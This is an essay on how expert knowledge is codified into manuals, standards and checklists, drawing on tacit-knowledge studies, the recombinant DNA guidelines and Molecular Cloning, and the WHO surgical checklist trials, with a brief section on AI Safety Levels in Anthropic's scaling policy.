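# How AI safety knowledge is turned into standards, manuals and checklists for practitioners

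## What is gained and lost when expert knowledge is written down for practitioners

Codification means turning a research or working community's knowledge into written instructions that outsiders can follow. Surgeons, pilots and laboratory biologists have long worked from such instructions. Engineers who build AI systems, and organisations that buy them, now have many of their own, in the form of checklists, documentation templates, risk-management frameworks, technical standards, and codes of practice tied to laws. Most of these engineers probably never read the AI safety research behind these documents, so they rely heavily on the drafters' choices about what to keep.

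An example from physics shows how much a short instruction can leave out. Sapphire rings for a very long time once it is set vibrating. Physicists measure this with the quality factor, or Q, which is higher the more slowly the vibration dies away. For about twenty years, Vladimir Braginsky's group at Moscow State University reported Q values of up to 400 million for sapphire at room temperature, but until the summer of 1999 nobody outside Moscow had measured more than about 50 million. To measure Q, an experimenter hangs a small crystal in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, sets it ringing and times the decay. Any energy that leaks into the thread lowers the reading. Braginsky and two colleagues addressed this in one line of a 1985 book, where they wrote that a film of fat, such as pork fat, is important where the thread touches the crystal.

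The sociologist Harry Collins's *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001) follows a group at Glasgow University that was trying to repeat the result. The line about fat was correct, and greasing turned out to be critical, but the line left out the conditions for doing it well. Too much fat lets the crystal wobble in its loop, and too little makes the thread stick and slip. The experimenters had no words for the right amount and judged it by the look of the band that the thread left on the crystal. The thread's material also mattered (the Russians used fine Chinese silk, Glasgow had used piano wire), as did its length and the sharpness of the clamp. The line omits the reason for greasing, which is that friction between thread and crystal drains energy, so a reader cannot tell whether another grease would work. It also omits how uncertain the measurement was. The Russian physicist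 who visited Glasgow would vary the set-up by tiny amounts for days before he believed a reading. The group got its first high reading in June 1999, during his second week in their laboratory, and the measurement stayed difficult even after that. The line doesn't mention dissent either, though some Western physicists distrusted the Moscow figures and one scientist told Collins that the experiments involved a great deal of "black magic".

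Advice to AI developers has similar gaps. "Test the model for dangerous capabilities before release" is sound, but a reader who has only that line does not know which capabilities to look for, how hard to look, how much a negative result proves, or which researchers think the usual tests measure the wrong thing.

### The forms of guidance

Drafters can put the same advice into several kinds of document, which differ in how binding and specific they are and in whether they prescribe an action ("run this test") or a result ("the model refuses at least a set percentage of such requests"). People use the names loosely and one document can mix several forms, so the table gives only the usual case.

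| Form | What it is | How binding | How specific | Action or result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Instructions, with some background, for doing a kind of work | Not binding, unless an employer insists on it | High | Actions |
| Checklist | A short list of items to confirm or discuss at a set point in a task | As binding as the employer or regulator makes it | High on what to check, low on how to do it | Mostly actions |
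| Playbook | A collection of suggested actions from which an organisation chooses | Not binding | Mixed | Actions |
| Standard | A document agreed in a recognised standards body, with requirements that let an auditor judge conformity | Binds those who claim conformity, or whom a contract or law obliges | From exact dimensions to general duties | Either |
| Code of practice | Commitments, voluntary to sign, that show one way to comply with a law | Binds signatories; the law itself applies to everyone it covers | Medium | Mostly actions, in service of results that the law names |
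| Template | A form with fixed headings to fill in | As binding as the employer or regulator makes it | High on headings, low on content | A record of what someone did or found |

A rule that specifies results lets engineers choose their method, but it needs a trustworthy way to measure those results. Where none exists, drafters specify actions instead, and an organisation can then do everything the document requires and still release something unsafe. Management-system standards, which cover how an organisation runs its processes, carry this risk. Exact instructions are easy to follow and check but go out of date quickly, while general ones last longer but require judgement that the reader may not have.

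In a standard, the verb shows how binding each provision is. The drafting rules of the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission reserve "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. A company can skip a recommendation and still claim to conform, but it can't skip a requirement, even if the committee privately thought the recommendation more important. RFC 2119, Scott Bradner's 1997 memo on the wording of internet specifications, is somewhat stricter about "should", allowing departures only for valid reasons and after weighing the consequences. Even a "shall" binds only those who have chosen to conform or been obliged to.

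A committee can write "shall" on the basis of one study or fifty, so readers can't tell from the word how strong the evidence is. Auditors also need something to inspect, which favours requirements that leave a trace, such as a record or a signed review. In practice, an auditor checks a requirement like "The organisation shall consider the risks to users" by asking for the minutes of the meeting where those risks were discussed.

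### Journal science and handbook science

Ludwik Fleck (1896–1961), a Polish-Jewish microbiologist, gave an early account of how research turns into reference knowledge in *Genesis and Development of a Scientific Fact* (1935). He distinguished journal science, found in research articles, from handbook science, the settled knowledge in reference works. Articles are provisional, fragmentary and personal, and the people who compile a handbook turn them into impersonal, collective and fixed facts. In *Total knowledge?*, a history of such handbooks, Grote (2020) stresses that Fleck compared this work to composing a mosaic rather than to simple collation. Fleck even held that facts, in the sense of proven knowledge, exist only in handbook science, and that journal articles contain only the disposition towards them.

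If Ludwik Fleck is right, outsiders need something fixed before they can use it, so drafters who strip out an author's hedges are not necessarily being careless. But fixing involves choices that few users can review. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ludwik Fleck* explains his picture of a developed field as a small esoteric circle of specialists surrounded by a wide exoteric circle, in which he put school teachers and engineers. Members of the outer circle are influenced by the specialists' way of thinking, reach it only through the specialists, and mostly trust them. The specialists in turn need outside support and recognition. In AI the boundary is less clear, because engineers at the large developers also do much of the research. Fleck's picture better fits the far greater number of people who build products on models that others have trained.

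### Knowledge that resists writing

Fleck wrote about statements, but much of expertise does not consist of statements. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the British philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing that something is the case from knowing how to do something, such as play chess or make a joke. He argued that knowing how does not reduce to knowing rules. If acting intelligently always required consulting a rule first, there would have to be a further rule for consulting that one, since this too can be done well or badly, and so on without end. At some point people must be able to act without consulting a rule. A manual therefore depends on readers who already know how to apply it, however complete its author tries to make it.

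Tacit knowledge is skill or judgement that people use but have not written down, and perhaps cannot. Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist turned philosopher, gave it that name in *Personal Knowledge* (1958). In his best-known example, a physicist can state the rule relating the curve of a bicycle's path to its speed and angle of imbalance, but cyclists do not know the rule, and learning it would not teach anyone to ride.

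These philosophical arguments leave open how much difference tacit knowledge makes when competent people have decent instructions. Collins (1974) studied this question in laser physics in *The TEA Set*. The TEA (transversely excited atmospheric pressure) laser was a carbon dioxide laser that ran at much higher gas pressure than earlier ones. A Canadian defence laboratory announced it early in 1970, after keeping it secret for two years. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had built the simpler version could build another in a few days. In the summer of 1971 Collins located seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. He interviewed their members at length, and later did the same at the five North American laboratories that had helped pass the technique to Britain. The laser suited the study because everyone could agree on whether it worked.

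Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even with preprints and internal reports. Several had tried, at a time when about thirteen papers citing the original article were appearing each quarter. The laboratories that succeeded had visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with another laboratory, and every source laboratory had built a working laser itself. Four of the twelve transfers Collins mapped involved someone moving for a longer period. Two respondents told him of failed attempts to learn from someone who knew all the details but had never built one.

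Secrecy is part of the explanation. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article always shows that its authors have done the thing but never gives enough detail for others to do it. But the source laboratories often did not know which details mattered. One of them supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very exact, and a receiving laboratory found the shapes impossible to make. Another British laboratory had filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, and an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. In this case the explicit instructions were more precise than the knowledge behind them, and the false precision did more harm than leaving the detail out would have done.

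Collins concluded that this kind of knowledge belongs to the person and the small culture that carry it, and that it passes unpredictably even between people who want to share it. He held that all knowledge rests partly on tacit rules, some of which may be impossible, even in principle, to put into words. Half a century later, he said in a 2021 *Physics Today* Q&A that science is more like learning a language or a culture than passing on separate bits of information.

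The laser study's support for such general claims is debatable. Collins himself wrote that a new experimental field probably suited his thesis unusually well, and that he could not rule out someone building the laser from published information alone. One article published at the time was so detailed, down to manufacturers' part numbers, that an American laboratory was trying to do this, although its staff had first telephoned the authors. Collins is less cautious in his later book *Changing Order* (1985), where he says flatly that no scientist succeeded using only written information. Pinch (2013), a sociologist who had worked with Collins, questions several of the empirical examples in Collins's writing on tacit knowledge and the conclusions he draws from them. The safest, narrower reading is that in a young field, where even the originators do not fully understand why a method works, competent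 outsiders can fail even when they have the published description.

For someone drafting guidance, the classification in the sapphire paper may be more useful than the original finding, because it separates kinds of tacit knowledge that writing can capture from kinds that it cannot:

- **Concealed knowledge** is what people leave out on purpose or for lack of space. They could write it down tomorrow.
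- **Mismatched salience** arises when the expert does not realise that the novice needs telling, and the novice does not know what to ask. It comes to light when they watch each other work.
- **Ostensive knowledge** needs pointing, showing or touching, like the right amount of grease.
- **Unrecognised knowledge** is a habit that matters without anyone knowing it. As the science matures people notice it, and then they can write it down.
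- **Uncognised knowledge** resembles the ability to form sentences in one's native language. People acquire it only by living among those who have it.

Collins adds that engineers can build a skill into equipment, so that people running a "turnkey" version of the experiment no longer need it. Written instructions should therefore improve as a field ages, which is a reason for caution about early AI safety documents.

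### Manuals, handbooks and the labour of keeping them current

Historians long paid more attention to discoveries than to the books from which people learned to apply them. *Learning by the book* (Creager, Grote and Leong, 2020) introduces a volume of twelve studies meant to correct this, with cases from ancient alchemy to computer algebra. The people who made these books mostly compiled, excerpted and indexed what others had written. They were more interested in reproducing accepted knowledge than in novelty or credit, so the modern idea of an author fits them badly, though their books often outsold the sources.

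The texts also kept changing. In the mid-seventeenth century, the English practitioner Thomas Brugis cut the traditional surgical manual down to recipe-like instructions and deliberately dropped the theory of the body. A later editor, Ellis Pratt, put the theory back, and readers were still adding notes in the margins in the nineteenth century. Chinese mathematicians kept *The Nine Chapters on Mathematical Procedures* usable by adding commentaries that adapted its procedures to new problems, and commentaries from different periods eventually became part of the text. Manuals in fast-moving subjects need constant updating, and users of a 1982 manual on gene cloning updated its methods themselves between editions. Creager and colleagues see this upkeep of old knowledge as a large part of science that a history of innovations misses.

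One of the studies reports a finding similar to Collins's. The developers of MACSYMA, an early computer system for algebra, wrote a reference manual and a shorter primer to teach mathematicians how to frame problems for it. Even mathematically advanced users kept going to conferences for in-person training. The developers nonetheless rejected the suggestion that tacit knowledge might be part of the problem with the manuals.

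"Manual" and "handbook" once meant much the same, a book to keep at hand. During the nineteenth century some handbooks grew too large for that. Grote's main example began as a convenient reference work in three volumes, which the German chemist Leopold Gmelin published between 1817 and 1819 to accompany his lectures. Work on the eighth edition started in the 1920s, and the editors expected it to take about a decade. It was finished shortly before 2000 and ran to more than seven hundred volumes. In the early 1960s a staff of over a hundred was adding 200,000 index cards a year to a stock of two million and still could not keep pace with the chemical literature. People complained that new volumes were out of date on the day they appeared. Since everything from the 1920s onwards belonged to the same edition, a volume several decades old could still be formally current.

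*Bergey's Manual of Determinative Bacteriology* had the same problem on a smaller scale. It started in 1923 as a single 461-page book for identifying microbes, and its editors eventually split it into a large systematic work for libraries and an abridged, spiral-bound version for the laboratory bench. Fleck had already observed that handbook knowledge is inevitably out of date. Grote points out that Fleck's German word, *überholt*, can also mean "overhauled", and he thinks this second sense describes the handbook's contribution at least as well.

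### The case for compression and the case against it

The laser study makes personal teaching seem indispensable, but such teaching is scarce and unevenly shared. One inventor of the TEA laser estimated that he travelled 86,000 miles in the year after the announcement, and said his development programme stopped for a full year because so many people wanted him to speak. The British laboratory that helped most of the others became less accessible as enquiries increased. Nearly every laboratory preferred to share information with those who could offer something in return, and one link existed because a scientist had been best man at a colleague's wedding. A document reaches people who have no such connections, and it can be useful without conveying everything. One study in the 2020 volume argues that Mendelian genetics spread more as a protocol than as a theory, and that biologists learned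 the protocol by working through the calculations in their copies of Mendel's paper.

A regulator, a customer or a court can also check what a company did against a written requirement, which nobody can do with a norm that exists only as a good team's habit. Critics can quote a written rule and argue against it.

The main loss is any sign of how uncertain the knowledge is. Instructions are written as commands, and a command based on decades of evidence looks the same as one based on a plausible guess. Readers who cannot tell them apart will defend both equally or, after one bad experience, distrust both. Creager and colleagues note that learning from a book can also narrow thinking by leaving out other ways of doing the work. In laser building, people who had the equations and the warning about tolerances had no reason to try a banister rail. A result that its discoverers considered tentative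 can thus become a requirement, and it remains one until somebody with the time and authority revises it, as the Gmelin volumes stayed on the shelf.

Drafters can reduce the loss while keeping documents short. Collins proposed that experimenters give a rough measure of difficulty in their papers by stating how long the first success took, how many attempts it needed, and how many it needs now. In his invented example, the first success took 17 months and about 165 runs, while a new sample afterwards took about seven runs. He conceded that under current conventions, reporting such difficulty would look like weakness. A similar note on the evidence behind each item would take up one line of a checklist or playbook, but every added line makes a busy engineer less likely to read to the end.

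## A laboratory manual and a set of safety rules for recombinant DNA

Within about a decade, molecular biologists wrote down both how to recombine DNA and how to do it safely. Recombinant DNA is DNA from different organisms that someone has joined in a test tube and that can multiply inside a living cell. The biologist cuts out a stretch of DNA with a restriction enzyme, a bacterial protein that cuts at particular sequences, and splices it into a vector, such as a small ring of bacterial DNA called a plasmid. The vector goes into a bacterium, usually *Escherichia coli*, which copies the foreign gene every time it divides. Biologists call this cloning a gene. Herbert Boyer's and Stanley Cohen's groups in California first cloned an animal gene, from a frog, in 1973.

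The safety rules appeared in 1976 and the best-known manual in 1982. Researchers find out within days if a laboratory procedure is bad, because the experiment fails, but they may never find out that a safety rule is bad. A rule that is too strict only loses them time, and one that is too lax may not lead to an accident for years.

### The manual

In the late 1970s, people who wanted to clone genes relied on "tricks" that they learned from letters, phone messages and notes from talks. Creager's *Recipes for recombining DNA* traces the manual that replaced much of this informal exchange to a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory. Nancy Hopkins, who had taught a course on tumour viruses there, argued that the laboratory should offer one on cloning and that it had to involve Tom Maniatis, whose group led the development of the methods. In 1980, 172 people applied for the sixteen places.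 Ed Fritsch, a postdoctoral researcher with Maniatis, assembled the reagents and adapted step-by-step protocols from the group's own work and the literature. The students worked through them for three weeks. Helen Donis-Keller, a course assistant, recalled that it was a lot of trouble to get the experiments working even with experts in the room.

James Watson, the laboratory's director, wanted to turn the course into a book. Maniatis agreed to write it if he had help, so Watson recruited Joe Sambrook, a tumour virologist on the staff. The three authors were already writing when the course ran again in 1981, so they could watch sixteen novices struggle with the draft instructions, which few people who write guidance get to do. *Molecular Cloning: A Laboratory Manual* came out in July 1982.

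According to the manual, its main task was "to compile, to verify, and, we hope to clarify", and few of its protocols were new. It cites published methods and credits colleagues for particular recipes, but many methods could not be traced to an originator, and it includes an apology to anyone left out. Hopkins felt that she should have been invited to be an author. Researchers soon cited the manual instead of the original papers, so the three people named on its cover were credited for the work of many others, much as one would expect from Ludwik Fleck's account of handbook science.

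The manual's instructions for pouring an agarose gel are very detailed. Biologists use these gels to sort pieces of DNA by length. They melt agarose, a powder extracted from seaweed, in a salt solution, pour it into a flat mould and stand a comb in it, so that the teeth leave a row of wells when the gel has set. They load DNA into the wells and apply a current, which draws short pieces through the gel faster than long ones. A dye, ethidium bromide, makes the DNA visible under ultraviolet light. The manual includes drawings that show where to put one's hands, tips about the comb, and engineering drawings with all the measurements needed to build the tank. Other pages have photographs of sample results. Pictures can convey some of the skill that Harry Collins thought had to be taught by pointing or showing.

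The reader still needed a machine shop, a supply of enzymes and enough laboratory training to notice when a gel had set badly. Creager describes the intended reader as a novice but not an amateur. Unlike the single line about pork fat and sapphire, the manual also gives reasons for its instructions. Each chapter begins with the biology behind its recipes, so that users can work out what has gone wrong. The chapter on plasmids opens with the remark that cloning in them is straightforward in principle, then covers the usual complications.

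The press sold 37,337 copies of the book in 1983, more than all its other titles together, and eventually sold over 200,000 across all editions. University courses adopted it, and one reviewer said its procedures nearly always worked in his laboratory. Stuart Orkin wrote in his *Nature* review of the second edition that the first had given virtually any experimentalist a reasonable expectation of success. Sales and reviews cannot show that people learned from the book alone, so its success may not contradict Collins's laser study, in which nobody had succeeded from written sources alone. By 1982 researchers could also order enzymes and plasmids from a catalogue, and many had a colleague nearby who had already cloned something.

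Some researchers complained that *Molecular Cloning* was out of date as soon as it appeared. The second edition, planned for 1984, did not come out until 1989, by which time the polymerase chain reaction, a way of copying DNA without bacteria, had changed how people cloned. It filled three volumes. Subscribers to a rival manual, *Current Protocols in Molecular Biology*, received new pages by post every quarter to insert in a loose-leaf binder. A postdoctoral researcher who inserted the pages for a Berkeley laboratory remembered "a terrible system". The third edition of *Molecular Cloning* came with a website, but few readers used its forum.

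Individual laboratories were better at keeping protocols current. Donis-Keller later ran a forty-person group at Washington University that tested published protocols, changed the quantities where necessary and kept the results in its own manual. Each entry listed who had written and tested the protocol, the date, how long the procedure took and its sources, so a newcomer could see roughly how much to trust it and whom to ask about it.

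### From Asilomar to the 1976 guidelines

Concerns about the safety of recombinant DNA arose as soon as the technique did. In July 1974 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences published a letter asking scientists worldwide to voluntarily put off certain experiments. The committee feared that a bacterium carrying, for example, a toxin gene or DNA from a tumour virus might escape and infect people. No recombinant DNA experiment was known to have produced a hazardous organism, but very few had been done.

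The letter also called for an international meeting, which took place at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, counts 155 participants, 21 of them from the news media. Attendance was by invitation, and most of those invited were doing or planning such research or were experts on its hazards. The organisers drafted a statement at the end of the third day, and the participants debated it section by section and voted by show of hands. An overwhelming majority agreed that most of the research could proceed with suitable precautions.

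The published summary, *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975), sorted experiments into four grades of risk and matched each with a grade of containment. It called these "interim assignments", to be raised or lowered in light of later experience. It advised against some experiments altogether for the time being, such as cloning toxin genes or DNA from highly pathogenic organisms.

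The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded nearly all the leading academic laboratories in the field, already had an advisory committee to turn such principles into rules. The committee produced three drafts. In December 1975 its members met with a line-by-line comparison of all three and voted on each item. Donald Fredrickson, then NIH's director, recalls this in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* as "scaling conjectural hazards by parliamentary procedure". He insisted on a public hearing before he issued the guidelines in June 1976. The Federal Register announcement, *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*, describes them as stricter than the Asilomar recommendations.

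The committee's guidelines appear in full in the National Institutes of Health (NIH)'s *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976). In the introduction, the committee wrote that the hazards might be "guessed at, speculated about, or voted upon" but that nobody could know them for certain without experimental data, most of which did not exist. It therefore decided to prohibit the most worrying experiments and match containment to the estimated hazard of the rest. Containment would start high and come down only when the assessed risk or the methods changed, and NIH would review everything at least once a year.

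Physical containment had four levels, P1 to P4, and NIH gave them the same names as the Asilomar grades. Each level added to the one before. The table lists the main features Berg and colleagues had proposed for each grade.

| Level | Grade | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | Minimal | Laboratory coats; no eating, drinking or smoking; prompt disinfection of contaminated material |
| P2 | Low | No pipetting by mouth; access for laboratory staff only; safety cabinets for work that creates aerosols |
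| P3 | Moderate | Gloves for infectious material; air pressure below that outside, so that air flows inwards; filters on vacuum lines |
| P4 | High | Air locks; a change of clothes on entry and a shower on leaving; treatment of exhaust air and waste |

*Doomsday*, Time magazine's report on the controversy, gives inserting harmless bacterial genes into *E. coli* as an example of P1 work, and experiments with animal tumour viruses as an example of P4. One of the first two new P4 laboratories was a white trailer behind a barbed-wire fence.

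Biological containment meant using organisms that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. The guidelines set three levels for *E. coli* K-12, a strain that laboratories had kept for decades and that does not usually colonise the human gut. EK1 used K-12 with existing vectors. For EK2, biologists had to weaken the bacterium or its vector until a cloned fragment had no more than one chance in 100 million of surviving in a natural environment. EK3 was to be safer still, but the committee declined to define the tests for it because no such system was in prospect. Fredrickson acknowledged that this amounted to a moratorium on experiments that required EK3.

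Each class of experiment was assigned a level on each of the two scales, and the committee sorted the classes largely by two assumptions. The first was that any protein a bacterium made from foreign DNA would do people the most harm if it resembled a human protein, as insulin from another animal does. The second, which NIH considered more concrete, was that tissue from animals closely related to humans is more likely to contain viruses that can infect humans. Experiments with DNA from primates, other mammals and birds therefore needed strict containment on both scales. Experiments with DNA from bacteria that naturally exchange genes with *E. coli* needed little more than careful routine practice, because the same combinations had presumably already occurred in nature.

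The rules for cold-blooded vertebrates show how fine these judgements became. Experiments with their DNA required P2 with EK2, or P3 with EK2 if the species produced a potent toxin. Some members thought EK1 was enough when the DNA came from embryos, which are less likely than adults to carry viruses. Others replied that viruses were not the main worry in these animals, so the tissue type should not matter. The committee voted 8 to 4 for EK1. Fredrickson's published decision recorded the vote, but a biologist who looked up the experiment found only "P2 + EK1".

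These were guidelines rather than regulations. Fredrickson notes that the verbs were mostly "should", though NIH changed some to "shall" after the hearing. At first the guidelines bound only researchers funded by NIH. Other federal agencies then agreed to impose them on the work they funded, and could use that funding to enforce them (Congressional Research Service, 1982). Private companies were still not bound. Scientists could raise an experiment's containment on their own judgement, and the guidelines required them to do so where necessary, but they needed approval from their institution and from NIH to lower it.

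### How NIH relaxed the rules

By Fredrickson's account, the guidelines needed revision within six months. The molecular biologists who drafted them had consulted too few specialists in infection, who better understood how unlikely K-12 was to become an epidemic pathogen. NIH had promised regular revision but set no procedure for it, and nobody had the power to make minor changes. The rules stayed almost unchanged for two and a half years.

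The advisory committee began work on a revision in January 1977, and in June a workshop at Falmouth, Massachusetts, brought together old and new information on the bacterial hosts and vectors. The committee's proposals went to a public hearing in December. According to the Harvard Crimson (1977), Bernard Davis, a Harvard bacterial physiologist, thought much of the evidence at the hearing pointed to far less danger than people had assumed. After another year of consultation, NIH released the new rules in December 1978, and they took effect on 2 January 1979. They exempted many experiments, reduced containment for others and provided for continuous revision, and even for abolishing the rules. The rules were relaxed further in the early 1980s.

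The evidence was strongest for K-12, a weakened strain of one bacterium. It supported the claim that K-12 was unlikely to cause an epidemic, but not the broader claim that recombinant DNA is safe. NIH had planned an experiment to measure the risk of putting DNA from a mouse tumour virus into bacteria, but opponents sued to stop it, and the first results came out only in March 1979, after the relaxed rules had taken effect. An accident-free record could not establish safety either, because it could mean that the precautions had worked or that there had never been much danger.

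When Shirley Tilghman and David Tiemeier cloned the first complete mammalian gene in 1977, they had to wear cumbersome protective gear and pick out tens of thousands of candidate clones inside a containment facility. Universities had very few of these facilities. After the revision, biologists could do most such work in ordinary laboratories. Many more of them wanted to learn how, and they became the readers of *Molecular Cloning*.

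Graded levels clearly helped committees act on uncertain judgements. A committee that could not say how dangerous an experiment was could still agree on a room, a strain and a set of habits, and the experiment could go ahead. Levels also made the rules simple to revise on paper, since moving a class of experiments from P3 to P2 changes one digit. But the American rules did not change until NIH had a procedure for revising them and officials with the authority to use it, whereas users of the manual could write corrections in their own copies.

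Laboratories now use a later version of the same scale, biosafety levels 1 to 4, which NIH and the Centers for Disease Control (CDC) set out in *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* (1984). Level 1 is for microbes that do not normally make healthy adults ill, and level 2 is for those that cause disease of moderate severity. Level 3 is for agents that can cause serious or fatal disease when people inhale them. Level 4 is for the most dangerous agents, often ones with no vaccine or treatment, such as the Ebola virus. Most of these organisms have a record of infecting people, so the grading is based on stronger evidence than the votes of 1975 and 1976 were.

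### The objection that the rules covered only laboratory accidents

Critics including Susan Wright, in *Molecular Politics* (1994), and J. Benjamin Hurlbut, in a 2015 essay on the legacy of Asilomar, object to the question the scientists at Asilomar chose to address. Genetic engineering raised disputes about military use, the alteration of human beings, commercial control and who should make the decisions. The critics argue that the scientists reduced these disputes to the problem of keeping bacteria inside a laboratory, on which they were the natural authorities. Once they had a technical answer, the research could resume and the other disputes seemed less urgent. The record gives this argument some support. Most of the invited participants had a professional interest in the work, and National Institutes of Health officials defined the guidelines' objective as protecting people and the environment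 from infection by possibly hazardous agents.

Defenders can point out that ethical and legal concerns were one of the five subject areas at Asilomar, and that NIH's environmental impact statement had a heading for deliberate misuse. A funding agency can require gloves and air locks, but it has neither the mandate nor the means to decide what genetic engineering should be used for. Waiting for agreement on everything might also have left laboratories without rules, since Fredrickson writes that by 1976 scientists were becoming less willing to follow the voluntary agreements. The wider argument continued after the guidelines were issued. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed a three-month moratorium on the research in 1976, members of Congress introduced twelve bills to regulate it, and in 1978 the government added more members of the public to the advisory committee.

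The critics seem right about how the question narrowed, but that is a weak reason to reject containment rules, which any broader policy would also have needed. The danger is treating "P3" as an answer to questions that nobody on the committee had considered.

### AI Safety Levels

In September 2023 the AI developer Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy with a scale of AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels. ASL-1 was for systems that posed no meaningful catastrophic risk, ASL-2 for models with early signs of dangerous capabilities, and ASL-3 for models that substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or could act autonomously to a limited degree. Anthropic initially left ASL-4 undefined, as the NIH committee had done with the tests for EK3. Unlike a microbiologist, who usually knows which organism is in the flask before choosing a laboratory, an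 AI developer has to train a model, at least partly, before testing what it can do.

The first version of Anthropic's policy also carried over the idea that work must stop when the required containment is unavailable. In it, Anthropic promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, keeping capability thresholds but dropping the unconditional promise to pause. In June 2026, it was still assessing its Mythos 5 model against a threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Semafor (2026), in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

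## The surgical safety checklist and the trials that tested it

In 2008 the World Health Organization (WHO) issued a short checklist for operating rooms. Researchers could test whether patients did better with it because major complications are common. Studies in industrialised countries put their rate after inpatient operations at between 3 and 17 per cent. Nobody could test the recombinant DNA rules this way, because there were no accidents to count. Researchers have now compared more than 200,000 operations, and they still disagree about how much the checklist helps.

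### The pilot's checklist

The idea for the checklist came from aviation. American regulations require airlines to give crews a check procedure for each type of aircraft, so that they don't have to rely on memory before starting the engines, taking off or landing. Typically one pilot reads an item from a card, and another checks or sets the control and answers aloud.

In 1987 a Northwest Airlines jet crashed just after leaving Detroit because the crew had not extended its flaps and slats, the movable parts of the wing that give extra lift at low speed. It was one of three American crashes within 15 months in which investigators named misuse of a checklist as a probable cause. Earl Wiener, who studied how people work with equipment, told the Northwest inquiry that he knew of no research on how to design a checklist. Degani and Wiener (1990) tried to provide some in *Human Factors of Flight-Deck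 Checklists*, a NASA study. They observed 42 crews from the cockpit on 72 flights, interviewed 15 airline pilots and read incident reports.

Many of Degani and Wiener's 16 guidelines deal with interruption and habit. They advise designers to split a long list into short ones and end each with a call that it is complete. The most critical items should come early, before anything can interrupt the crew, and items that may need resetting before take-off, such as flaps, should appear on more than one list. Pilots should answer with the actual setting, because a bored pilot can say "checked" without looking. Degani and Wiener also warned that crews under pressure to leave on time hurry the list or skip it, and that nobody can force a captain to use it. They based all this on observation and judgement rather than experiments, and acknowledged that some of the guidelines conflict.

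The trials did not settle how long a checklist should be. The Flight Safety Foundation (1991) wrote that an engineer who wants to verify the whole aircraft will include every item, while a psychologist will want a list that suits the limits of its users.

### What is on the WHO checklist

WHO published long guidelines for safe surgery in 2008, and a group led by the surgeon Atul Gawande at Harvard condensed them into 19 items. The surgical team pauses three times to go through the items aloud. The team uses some items to confirm that someone has done a specific task, and others, which have no right answer, to get its members talking.

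| Pause | Steps to confirm | Items that make the team talk |
|---|---|---|
| Sign in, before anaesthesia | Patient's identity, consent, procedure and site; site marked; pulse oximeter (a clip that measures oxygen in the blood) working; allergies; airway; preparations for heavy bleeding | None |
| Time out, before the first cut | Identity, site and procedure again; antibiotics given within the past hour; scans on display | Everyone gives their name and role; surgeon, anaesthetist and nurses each raise their concerns |
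| Sign out, before the patient leaves the room | Procedure recorded; needles, sponges and instruments counted; specimens labelled; equipment faults reported | Surgeon, anaesthetist and nurse discuss the patient's recovery |

The evidence for these items varies a great deal, and antibiotics have some of the strongest. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) cites studies going back to the 1960s in which giving antibiotics properly cut wound infections by 33 to 88 per cent. For team briefings, it cites work linking good teamwork to far fewer complications and deaths, but teams that communicate well may also be better in other ways. Some checks, such as confirming which side to operate on, guard against errors so rare that a study of a few thousand patients could not detect a change.

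### The first study: eight hospitals

Most of the argument is about three studies. The first is by Haynes and colleagues, with Gawande as senior author. The second is *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014), and the third is *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues, 2015). In the table, "not significant" means chance alone could easily have produced the difference.

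| Study | Design | Operations without and with the checklist | Deaths | Complications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haynes and colleagues | Before and after, eight hospitals in eight countries | 3,733 and 3,955 | 1.5% to 0.8% | 11.0% to 7.0% |
| Urbach and colleagues | Before and after, 101 hospitals in Ontario | 109,341 and 106,370 | 0.71% to 0.65% (not significant) | 3.86% to 3.82% (not significant) |
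| Haugen and colleagues | Randomised order of introduction, two hospitals in Norway | 2,212 and 2,263 | 1.6% to 1.0% (not significant) | 19.9% to 11.5% |

The eight hospitals ranged from large hospitals in cities such as Seattle and London to a district hospital in Ifakara, Tanzania. In one to four operating rooms at each, a trained data collector recorded what happened to every eligible patient aged 16 or over, for up to 30 days in hospital. After the first round of data, the researchers told each hospital where its care had fallen short. The hospital then introduced the checklist over a week to a month, with help from lectures, a video and a visit by the researchers. The results therefore measure the combined effect of the feedback, the training and the checklist.

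A before-and-after study can show that outcomes changed, but not what would have happened without the checklist. Care might have been improving anyway, or staff might have worked more carefully because they knew researchers were tracking results (the Hawthorne effect). Haynes and colleagues replied that the study lasted less than a year, that American surgical data showed no comparable improvement in 2007, and that an observer's presence in the room made no difference to the result. The last point is weaker than it looks, because teams knew about the study even when no observer was present.

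At one of the poorer hospitals, the share of patients who got antibiotics at the right time rose from 30 to 96 per cent, and wound infections fell from 20.5 to 3.6 per cent. The better timing could plausibly explain the fall in infections. At one of the richer hospitals, complications fell from 11.6 to 7.0 per cent, even though staff carried out all six of the safety steps that the researchers measured for 94.1 per cent of patients before the checklist was introduced and 94.2 per cent afterwards. The team briefings may have helped, or the cause may have been something other than the checklist. The researchers could not tell which, because they were unable to measure how often teams held the briefings.

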